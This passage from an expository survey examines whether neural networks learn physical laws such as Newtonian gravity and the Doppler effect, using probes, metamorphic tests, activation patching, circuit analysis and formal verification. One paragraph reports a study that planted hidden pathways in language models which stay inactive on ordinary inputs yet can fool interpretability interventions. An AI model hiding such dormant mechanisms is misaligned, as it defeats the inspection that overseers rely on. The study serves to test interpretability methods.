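The model's predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, the model's mean squared error was about a thousandth of what you would get by assuming the planet stays where it is.

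### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the law carries over to new tasks. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to fill the gaps in its data in one way rather than another. A physicist with a few measurements of some new property of a planet would guess that it depends on masses, positions and velocities. The inductive bias probe checks whether a network extrapolates in the same way after fine-tuning, which means further training on a new task, usually with few examples. It works as follows:

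1. List the variables that matter under the law, which together make up the state. Here these are six numbers for the masses, relative position and relative velocity.
2. Invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks with 100 examples each. Every answer was a weighted sum of the six numbers, and the weights differed between tasks.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each task. This gives 100 networks.
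4. Run all of them on the same new inputs, and measure how similar their predictions are for each pair of inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state instead of the orbit.
6. Group the pairs by the oracle's similarity score and compare it with the network's average score in each group. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, the points lie on a diagonal line.

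In the orbit experiment, the similarity score in step 4 is

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the network after fine-tuning on dataset $D$ and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over the datasets. A score near zero means that the predictions for the two inputs are nearly the same whatever the task. For example, take one planet at one moment, and describe its past once with weekly positions and once with half-yearly ones. The state is the same, so each fine-tuned network should give the same answer to both.

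The transformer did badly, as its fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. MIT's news article on the study, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, quotes a stricter ideal, a world model that can adapt "to any possible task". The probe was much less demanding, since all 100 tasks were weighted sums of six numbers.

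An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why predicting orbits well doesn't show that a model has learned gravity. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Training a network to predict the next item rewards it only for learning what that prediction requires.

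### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force directly. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true force vectors, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on five samples of its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$.

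| Sample | Best formula for the predicted force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues used an oracle that predicts each force from the two training examples with the most similar true state. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the procedure can find the law when the predictions follow it.

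Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas support the weaker conclusion that the network failed to follow Newton's law, but it need not contain five other laws. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If five samples of that function give five unrelated formulas, then probably no short formula fits it well, and the search returned whichever mixture of sines, cosines and exponentials came closest each time.

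The oracle also had an unfair advantage because it received the masses, while the transformer received only positions. A small planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so no network could work out the force on it from its path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. Their stronger answer to the objection was to train another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and their paths reveal both masses. That transformer did no better on the inductive bias probe, and symbolic regression gave $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong.

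They also tried the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each system, the models received 450 positions and the force's strength at ten of them, but weren't told that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though such models can easily write down Newton's law. The models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### Whether the coordinates caused the failure

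In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure partly to the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers called an embedding, which starts out random. Before training, the embedding of bin 3,000 is no more similar to that of bin 3,001 than to that of bin 6,000, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear fit from embeddings to coordinates has an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A circular orbit reconstructed this way appears as four fuzzy clouds, and an inverse-square force is hard to calculate without accurate distances.

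Liu and colleagues studied the problem on a smaller scale with sine waves. With $D$ training tokens (one per recorded position) and $V$ bins, they found

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. At larger scales, extra data helped less.

Rounding positions to bins also hides the force more directly. Each bin is 0.0143 AU wide. In one week, the Sun's gravity shifts the Earth by about 0.0145 AU, or about one bin, from where it would be if it repeated the previous week's movement. For a planet 10 AU from the Sun, the shift is a hundredth of a bin. A network that receives weekly positions can't calculate a force that weak from the last few positions and has to use a longer stretch of the orbit.

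Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. At first, errors built up quickly when the network made long forecasts from its own outputs. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, and with well-chosen settings, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size. The researchers then varied the context, which is the number of past positions the network receives, and used linear probes to look in its activations for the force and the parameters of the planet's elliptical orbit.

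| Context | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for ellipse parameters | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Worse |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Better |

Two positions are enough under Newton's laws. If $x_t$ is the position at step $t$, $a_t$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta t$ a short time between steps, then

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

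The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A network given only two positions has to compute something close to that last term to predict well. Given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it. Such a fit averages out the errors in individual positions, so it forecasts better over long periods.

The value of 0.999 is less surprising given the same equation, which can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A linear probe can therefore approximately recover the acceleration from any activations that contain the two inputs and an accurate prediction. Liu and colleagues also gave every star the same mass, so their network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from linear probes alone.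 That evidence shows that the force can be read from the activations, but not that the law would carry over to the tasks in the inductive bias probe.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it should measure

In another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning overwrites the physics a network has learned. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of extracting the force from it, testing each on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range.

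| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

After full fine-tuning, the activations contained less information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but just as much about mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The poor result of the control probe on the raw positions shows that the network had transformed the positions into a form from which the force is easier to read.

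This is good evidence that a fine-tuning test can miss information the network contained, but weaker evidence that the network had learned Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83 per cent of the variation in the force, and the formula they extracted has the right $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover function of distance and the star's mass. Their reply also concerns whether information can be read from the network, while Vafa and colleagues asked whether the law carries over. A network that loses track of distance when trained on a few forces has not carried the law over, although a fairer set of examples might have given a better result.

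Fine-tuning can also make the original network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulated supernovae, but the networks predicted them badly. A linear probe for energy had an average error of 140 per cent, and full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent. The network had probably learned the new task from the labelled examples, so success after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the network had already learned the physics.

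Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and looked for changes in training that would help. They fine-tuned each network on 25 known forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain transformer averaged 0.337 over 16 cases. A version that used positions relative to the star, with an extra training objective for how each body's representation changes over time, reached 0.544. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, this version scored 0.413 and the plain transformer 0.271.

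So the bins don't rule out improvement, but even the better score is poor. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of 57 degrees from the correct direction, which is always straight toward the star. The scores also come from a single training run of each network.

### What a linear probe shows

A successful linear probe shows that some weighted sum of the activations gives the quantity, but not that the network calculates that sum or needs it. One of the networks for the three water tanks had no unit for the total, yet a linear probe would recover the total perfectly, because the total is the sum of the inputs.

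Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether a network uses a physical quantity that a probe can read from its activations. They trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum, and a linear probe read the pendulum's energy from the activations with an $R^2$ of 1.00. They then overwrote the part of the activations that the probe used with its value from a different state, a form of activation patching. If the network used the energy, its prediction should have changed in step with the new value, but the correlation between the two changes was −0.01. For a body orbiting under an inverse-square force, the probe had an $R^2$ of 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02.

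This makes sense, because position and velocity already determine the next state, so the network doesn't need the energy. As Liao and Cao point out, the experiment can underestimate how much the network uses the energy, because it overwrites the energy in only one direction of the activations and the network may hold other copies. The result also may not hold for force, which is much more closely tied to the next position than energy is.

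A failed probe isn't conclusive either. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but had different amounts of drag. A linear probe recovered the drag from one network much less accurately than was possible from the raw observations. Yet that network's predictions of how far a released object would glide varied with drag at 1.04 times the true rate. A probe recovered the drag almost perfectly from another network, but that network wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

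Probing also finds only the quantities that researchers look for. When it finds several, as with force and ellipse parameters in the networks of Liu and colleagues, the $R^2$ values don't show which of them the network uses.

### Kepler's laws or Newton's

Before Newton, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the square of its period is proportional to the cube of the orbit's size. A model could make accurate predictions without having learned even these laws. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical network that fits smooth curves to a planet's recorded positions in the sky over time. The curves could match the record very well without representing an ellipse or the Sun.

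The 100-position network seems closer to following Kepler's laws than to just fitting a curve through the points, and Kepler's ellipses are correct for a planet alone with its star. Whether we call such a network lawful therefore depends on whether we mean Kepler's laws or Newton's. The data can't distinguish between the two. Vafa and colleagues ignored the pull between planets and generated each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time. A network that continued these ellipses perfectly would satisfy both Kepler's laws and Newton's on every orbit in the data.

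The two sets of laws also overlap considerably. If two planets are in circular orbits around the same star, one at 1 AU with a period of 1 year and the other at 4 AU, Kepler's third law gives the outer planet a period of 8 years, since $8^2 = 4^3$. Their speeds are $2\pi$ and $\pi$ AU per year. Acceleration in a circular orbit is the speed squared divided by the radius, so their accelerations are about 39.5 and 2.47 AU per year squared. The outer planet is four times as far from the star and its acceleration is 16 times smaller, as the inverse-square law requires. A network that represents orbits in Kepler's terms therefore has enough information to calculate the acceleration, even if it never does.

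Once the masses are fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and the reverse is also true, so Kepler's variables and Newton's describe the same states. But the 100 tasks in the inductive bias probe used weighted sums of Newton's variables, which are complicated functions of Kepler's. A poor score could mean that the transformer did not represent the state, or that it represented the state in other variables. Repeating the probe with tasks based on the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse would help distinguish these possibilities.

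*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated orbits whose internal signals have frequencies that scale with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991. Kepler's third law requires −1.5. Any signal that repeats once per orbit would match the law this closely, because the simulated planets obey it. The match is good evidence that the network tracks the orbital period, but it reveals little about how the network predicts the next position.

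Under Kepler's second law, the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which amounts to conservation of angular momentum. This can be checked from a network's forecasts without looking inside it. Christou and colleagues found that their most accurate network broke this law more than a less accurate one did. The most accurate network had a mean squared position error of 0.063 AU² and an angular-momentum drift of 0.61 on their scale, while the other had an error of 0.203 AU² and a drift of 0.45.

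We can distinguish a Keplerian network from a Newtonian one by their predictions only in a system where the two laws disagree. If a second heavy planet pulls on the first, the first no longer follows an exact ellipse. Newton's law still applies once we add the extra force, but a network that only continues ellipses will drift away from the true path. Newton's law also has limits. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than the law predicts, and we need general relativity to explain the difference.

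## Testing how a model responds to controlled physical changes

In an intervention test, researchers change one physical quantity, calculate from the law what must follow, and compare the model's response with the calculation. They don't need a recording of what really happens under the changed conditions. For example, they could add a second heavy planet to a network's input to see whether the network follows Kepler's laws or Newton's.

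Radar offers a simple law to practise on. The echo from a moving object comes back at a slightly different frequency from the wave that the radar sent out, and the Doppler law gives the difference as

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda},$$

where $v$ is the object's speed along the line to the radar and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. A 5.8 GHz radar has a wavelength of about 0.052 m, so a speed of 1 m/s shifts the frequency by 38.7 Hz, or about 39 Hz. At 2 m/s the shift must be exactly twice as large, 77.4 Hz. A model that predicts 38.7 Hz for the first speed and 60 Hz for the second has a residual of −17.4 Hz on the second, however well it fits the recorded data.

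### Changes with a known effect

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and it also works when experts know only the direction of the effect. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, trained a neural network on weather and river-flow records from 671 American river basins. They then raised the temperature by 1 °C and kept rainfall unchanged. In warm, low-lying basins with little snow, this should reduce the flow because more water evaporates. The network often predicted more flow, especially during floods, although it fitted the records very well. When they retrained it only on basins with an average elevation below 300 metres, it still fitted the records well, and most of its responses had the expected sign.

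The expected response could itself be wrong. Reichert and colleagues considered whether the network's predicted response was more accurate than the experts' expectation, since its training data covered basins with many different climates. They thought this less plausible once they saw how much the predicted response depended on the choice of training basins.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) reports a similar test, in which researchers gave AI climate models sea surface temperatures 2 and 4 degrees higher than the recorded ones. The models' responses differed far more than in ordinary evaluations. In some, as in a physics-based model, the air over the sea warmed about as much as the water, and the air over land warmed more. Others underestimated the warming even over the sea. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes a test of whether changing one variable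 in an AI weather model also changes the others. Researchers gave four models perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure partway through a 60-day forecast, and two of the models adjusted the other variables sensibly, even in the tropics.

A failed test counts against a model only if the law applies to the changed input. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, check this before they run a test. For water flowing past a cylinder, reflecting the input should reflect the predicted flow only if the channel and its boundaries are symmetric. One of their surrogates had a typical error of about 2 per cent per step and broke mirror symmetry by roughly ten times as much. They don't count this as a clear violation, because the set-up was only approximately symmetric. For air flowing fast over a wing, they rejected a test that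 assumed constant density, because the density changes. They also require the tolerance to exceed the numerical error in measuring the residual, so that a failure can't come from the measurement alone.

### Two scores for the Doppler law

In *MoCap2Radar*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2025) trained a transformer to use a person's movements to predict what a radar would record. Twelve cameras tracked 53 reflective markers on one walking man while a 5.8 GHz radar recorded the echoes. The network receives one second of marker positions and predicts the strength of the echo at each frequency. A series of these predictions forms a spectrogram, which shows how the echo changes over time. The training data don't explicitly include velocities or Doppler frequencies, so the network has to infer speeds from changes in position.

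Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?*, tested whether these models follow the Doppler law. They trained the models on walks along fixed diagonals and tested them on a free walk with frequent changes of speed and direction. They reduced each predicted spectrum to its centroid, the power-weighted average frequency. They then calculated a reference centroid from the law by averaging the Doppler frequencies of all the markers, giving more weight to larger body parts. The alignment score is the correlation between the predicted and reference centroids over the walk.

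The scaling score measures the response to a change in speed. Chen and colleagues multiplied all the velocities by a factor $\alpha$ and estimated the factor $\alpha_{\text{pred}}$ by which the predicted centroids changed. They did this for ten factors from 0.1 to 1.0, so they only ever slowed the motion down, which kept the shifts within the radar's range. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_k (\alpha_k - \alpha_{\text{pred},k})^2}{\sum_k (\alpha_k - \bar\alpha)^2},$$

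where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the ten factors. A perfectly proportional response scores 1. If the output doesn't change at all, $\alpha_{\text{pred}}$ is always 1 and the score is $1 - 2.85/0.825 = -2.45$.

They also reversed the velocities, which should reverse the sign of every shift. The last column of the table gives the share of moments at which the predicted sign reversed. All figures are averages over six training runs.

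| Network | Mean error (dB) | Alignment | Scaling | Alignment after reversal | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 8.03 | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Original transformer | 4.76 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Transformer with markers grouped by body part | 4.82 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Grouped, no spatial attention | 4.73 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Grouped, no temporal attention | 4.95 | 0.30 | −1.12 | −0.27 | 0.05 |
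| Grouped, no attention | 5.00 | 0.28 | −0.09 | −0.28 | 0.06 |

Spatial attention lets the network combine markers within a frame, and temporal attention lets it compare frames. Replacing temporal attention with a plain average over frames raises the mean error only from 4.82 to 4.95 dB, but alignment falls from 0.93 to 0.30 and the scaling score from 0.92 to −1.12. A network would score about −1.12 if its output moved only about a fifth as far as it should.

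The simple baseline, which has one hidden layer and no attention, also shows why a single physics score isn't enough. It scores 0.65 on scaling, although its alignment is close to zero. A network can predict the wrong frequency at every moment and still halve its prediction when the speed halves. Chen and colleagues suggest that the baseline is nearly linear, so that scaling the motion scales the output. This can't be the whole explanation, because a response proportional to velocity would also change sign when the velocity does, and the baseline's response did so only 31 per cent of the time.

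Together, the two scores check whether frequency is proportional to velocity, but not whether the constant is $2/\lambda$. A network that had learned $f = v/\lambda$ would predict 19 Hz for 1 m/s instead of 39 Hz. It would still score 1 on both, because its centroids would correlate perfectly with the reference and scale perfectly relative to its own earlier predictions. Reporting the average difference in hertz between the network's centroids and the reference would also check the constant.

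The reversal results are the weakest part of the evidence that these networks follow the law. With temporal attention, the predicted sign reversed correctly about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Chen and colleagues describe the networks without temporal attention as performing at chance, but their scores of 0.05 and 0.06 are far below it, meaning the predicted sign stayed the same about 95 per cent of the time. The alignment scores for these networks fit this, since a correlation of about 0.3 would become about −0.3 if the reference reversed and the prediction hardly changed. These networks seem to have almost no information about whether the man is approaching or receding.

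### From the response to the components behind it

The two scores concern outputs only. In *LAWFUL*, Chen and colleagues went on to ask which components inside the original transformer produce the Doppler response. Their framework compares the network with a physics model, here the Doppler law, in four steps:

1. Map the network's inputs to the quantities in the law. Here a formula turns the marker positions into radial velocities, the speeds towards or away from the radar.
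2. Map both outputs to one shared quantity. For the network this is the centroid of the predicted spectrum, and for the law it is the weighted average of the markers' Doppler frequencies.
3. Choose a family of physical changes. Chen and colleagues multiplied each marker's movement towards or away from the radar by $\alpha$ and left its sideways movement alone.
4. Measure how closely the two responses agree over the whole family. They used the same kind of formula as for the scaling score, but negative factors now belong to the family too.

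The network's consistency score was 0.988 out of a possible 1.

Chen and colleagues used activation patching to find the components responsible. They ran the network on an original walk and on a changed one, then ran the original again with some of its activations replaced by those from the changed walk. For example, if the original walk gives a shift of 39 Hz and the changed walk has 0.3 times the speed, the correct shift for the changed walk is about 12 Hz. A candidate circuit is sufficient if patching it alone brings the prediction down to about 12 Hz. It is necessary, in their sense, if patching every other component leaves the prediction near 39 Hz.

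The transformer's spatial and temporal parts each have eight attention heads and one feed-forward block, giving 18 components that can be patched. Chen and colleagues built up circuits by repeatedly adding whichever component helped most, then removing any new ones that weren't needed. Three temporal components recovered about half of the consistency score, six components recovered 82 per cent, and nine recovered 91 per cent. Seven of those nine are in the temporal part, which is consistent with the earlier finding about temporal attention. Patching the other nine components instead gave a score of about −2.5, roughly the same as a network that doesn't respond at all.

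As a control, they patched the same nine components with activations from a random moment of the changed walk. The score then fell by 3.05 instead of 0.09, so the result depends on the content of the activations and not just on which components are patched.

Chen and colleagues also looked at how the attention heads respond to speed. A head's pattern determines how much weight each frame gets, and its values are the information it takes from those frames. Patching only the patterns of the circuit's heads recovered about 65 per cent of the score, while patching only the values left it below zero. One important head attends mostly to the earliest frames and another mostly to the latest. A linear probe could hardly read the markers' radial velocities before temporal attention ($R^2$ of 0.02) but did much better on the combined heads (0.76). They infer that the network estimates speed by comparing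 positions at different times, and that it adjusts the time gap to the speed. The comparison of frames is well supported, but the adjustable gap is more speculative because they did not test it separately.

### Sideways motion and high speeds

The Doppler law also implies that some changes should have little or no effect. Movement across the line of sight causes almost no shift, so Chen and colleagues removed all the radial movement and scaled only the sideways part. The network's response stayed small, as the law requires. When they scaled the sideways movement to zero as well, the body stood still, so the shift should have vanished. The full network met this condition and the nine-component circuit nearly did, but the other nine components were far from meeting it.

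The radar can resolve radial speeds up to 2.6 m/s, which corresponds to a shift of about 100 Hz. The fastest speed in the training data, averaged over the body, was 2.24 m/s. Chen and colleagues therefore took factors between −1.16 and 1.16 as the valid range, since $2.6/2.24 \approx 1.16$. The network followed the law closely within this range. They also tested factors between −2 and 2, and both the network and the circuit stopped following the law outside the valid range.

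They call this range the law's domain of validity, but the radar sets the limit. The Doppler law still holds for a person running at 4 m/s, though this radar can't record the resulting 155 Hz shift. The network also never saw such speeds in training, and Chen and colleagues say they can't separate this cause from the radar's limit. The network has therefore learned the law only for speeds the radar could measure, which is all anyone could expect from its data, and using it for runners would be a mistake.

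### A high score and many wrong signs

The consistency score uses one slope per factor, fitted over the whole walk, so errors at different moments can cancel. The score can therefore be as high as 0.988 over a range that includes reversed motion, even though the same architecture got the sign right only 70 per cent of the time in the earlier study.

A fitted slope can be correct even when individual predictions are wrong. Suppose the predicted shifts at four moments are 20, 20, −20 and −20 Hz. After the velocities are reversed, they should be −20, −20, 20 and 20 Hz. A network that instead predicts −45, 5, 45 and −5 Hz has a fitted slope of exactly −1, which is correct, but every prediction is off by 25 Hz and half of the signs are wrong. Unlike the slope, the alignment score falls when predictions scatter. The original transformer's score dropped from 0.95 to 0.66 on reversed motion, as we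 would expect if its response were right on average but often wrong at particular moments.

For negative factors, the nine-component circuit also stops following the law sooner than the full network does. Chen and colleagues suggest that components outside the circuit may handle the change of sign. If so, the circuit explains the network's response to speed but only part of its response to direction.

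The tests also leave several kinds of violation unexamined:

- They reduce each spectrum to its centroid. A spectrum with all its power at 40 Hz has the same centroid as one with half at 0 Hz and half at 80 Hz.
- They scale the whole body's motion by the same factor. A network that tracked only the torso would pass, and changing the speed of one arm would expose it.
- They compare the network's response with its own earlier prediction, so a wrong constant in the law would again go unnoticed.
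- They use a finite set of factors and recorded walks, so a violation could occur between them. Ruling that out takes a proof.

The Doppler law is also linear in a single variable, so it is easy to choose which changes to test. For gravitation, a tester would have to change each mass and the distance separately, and check that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear laws and larger models may need different mappings, changes and search methods.

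Within these limits, the studies provide good evidence that the transformer's average Doppler response is proportional to radial speed for ordinary walking. This supports the second of the four claims, that a model's outputs obey a named law under the tested conditions. The patching results also support the fourth claim, about internal computation, but patching has its own problems.

### States that no input produces

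*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, lists the main risks of patching. The patched activations may carry several correlated quantities at once, they may put the network into a state that never occurs naturally, several circuits may produce the same behaviour, and the explanation may hold only for a narrow dataset. *LAWFUL* is exposed to the second risk because half of the patched network processes a slow walk while the other half processes a normal one, which never happens when the network processes a single walk.

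In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) investigated how badly this can mislead. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test sentence, so the models' behaviour didn't change. An intervention could still activate the pathways and produce the expected answer through them. The problem was worst with methods that train the intervention to find an effective direction among the activations. On a pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of one such method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual units outside their natural range.

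This shows what can go wrong, but not how often. When Liu and Chen looked for similar effects in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one trained method that they had deliberately prevented from using the genuine signal. Their check can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual. *LAWFUL* copies activations from real runs and doesn't train its interventions, so it avoids the worst case, but nobody has run this kind of check on the radar network.

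### Whether there is only one circuit

Other sets of components in the network might implement the Doppler law as well as these nine do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to examine completely. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR (1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), they found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit had more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

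They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly by the usual patching criterion, in a total of 159 ways. Larger networks had more explanations, but training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. They caution that tiny networks trained on tiny tasks may not represent large ones.

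Later work found the same problem in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each scored 100 per cent with everything else switched off. The circuits shared only 96 connections. However, an automated search chose these connections from about 32,500 by optimising performance on the task, and such a search can assemble a working circuit that the full model doesn't rely on.

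Their data also show that a necessity test can make a circuit look indispensable when another circuit could do the same job. The second circuit works perfectly alone, but removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections, and the model's accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about what guessing would give. Similarly, the failure of the other nine components in the radar network doesn't prove that only the chosen nine could carry the response.

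In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of 12 neurons in three language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and patching a group could change the answer from Paris to France. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer.

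Yavuz also found that comparing a group of neurons with randomly chosen ones is too weak a control. In another model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other questions changed nothing, so they carried no detectable information about the particular question. The circuit in *LAWFUL* passed the random-moment control, which is of this more demanding kind.

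Another problem arises when researchers train the mapping between a network and an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that a flexible enough mapping can match almost any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights scored perfectly on the patching test even though they couldn't do the task. This is little problem for *LAWFUL*, because its mappings are fixed physical formulas and aren't trained.

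Non-uniqueness matters to an engineer who wants to repair the network's handling of direction and has to know which components to change, but it doesn't affect the consistency score of 0.988, which depends only on outputs. Chen and colleagues' step-by-step search examined a small fraction of the possible circuits, and they note that it doesn't guarantee the smallest one. The radar network has only 18 components, so all 48,620 subsets of nine could be tested to find out whether many others work as well as the nine they found.

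## Proving that a constraint holds for every input

The radar network followed the Doppler law closely at the speeds Chen and colleagues tested, but there are infinitely many speeds between those. Verification covers all these speeds by proving that every input that meets one condition produces an output that meets another, as in Kumar's rule about deep groundwater.

### A pendulum that must not gain energy

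An early physical example comes from Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*. They trained a network on simulated swings of a pendulum with friction. It receives the bob's horizontal position $w$, its height $h$ and its angular velocity $\omega$, and predicts the same three numbers a moment later. For a bob of mass $m$ on a rod of length $l$, the energy is

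$$E = mgh + \tfrac{1}{2} m l^2 \omega^2,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction removes energy and nothing adds any, so the network $f$ should satisfy

$$E(f(x)) \le E(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S.$$

The choice of the set $S$ matters as much as the inequality. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) states the pendulum property for all inputs. Qin and colleagues tested it only near states from the test data, because it is hard to say which inputs are reasonable. For each state, they tried to prove that the property holds throughout a small box in which every number differs from the original by at most $\delta$. "70 per cent verified" means that the proof succeeded for 70 per cent of the boxes.

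A box defined this way also contains states that no pendulum can reach. The rod keeps the bob on a circle, but the box lets $w$ and $h$ vary independently. A violation at such a state counts against the network even though the law doesn't apply there.

Searching for a counterexample takes the least computation of any way to test the claim. A program starts at a point in the box and repeatedly moves in the direction that raises $E(f(x)) - E(x)$ fastest. The claim is false if the difference ever becomes positive, but a search that finds no positive value doesn't prove the claim, since it may have stopped at a local peak.

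### Exact solvers

An exact solver takes the network's arithmetic as a list of equations, adds the condition that the output breaks the property, and determines whether any real numbers satisfy the whole list. Any numbers that do are a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds for every input in the set.

Take a tiny network with two ReLU units,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1,$$

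and the claim that $f(x)$ is never negative. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, which makes four combinations. Since $x + 0.5$ is at least 0.5, the first ReLU always passes its input through, and two combinations remain. If $x$ is positive, the output is $(x + 0.5) - x = 0.5$. If $x$ is zero, it is $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$. Neither is negative, so no counterexample exists.

Checking one combination of active and inactive ReLUs takes only linear arithmetic, but a network with $n$ ReLUs can have $2^n$ combinations. With 16 ReLUs there can be 65,536, and with 300 there can be more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Solvers rule out many combinations without examining them one by one, but the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Qin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond a few thousand parameters.

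An equivalent encoding, which Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, gives each ReLU a switch $b$ that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input $z$ always lies between $\underline{z} < 0$ and $\overline{z} > 0$, its output $y$ must satisfy

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le \overline{z}\, b, \quad y \le z - \underline{z}\,(1 - b).$$

Setting $b = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $b = 0$ forces $y = 0$. An optimiser can then maximise the residual over all inputs and switches, which shows whether the constraint holds for every input and gives the size of the worst violation.

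### Bounds by hand

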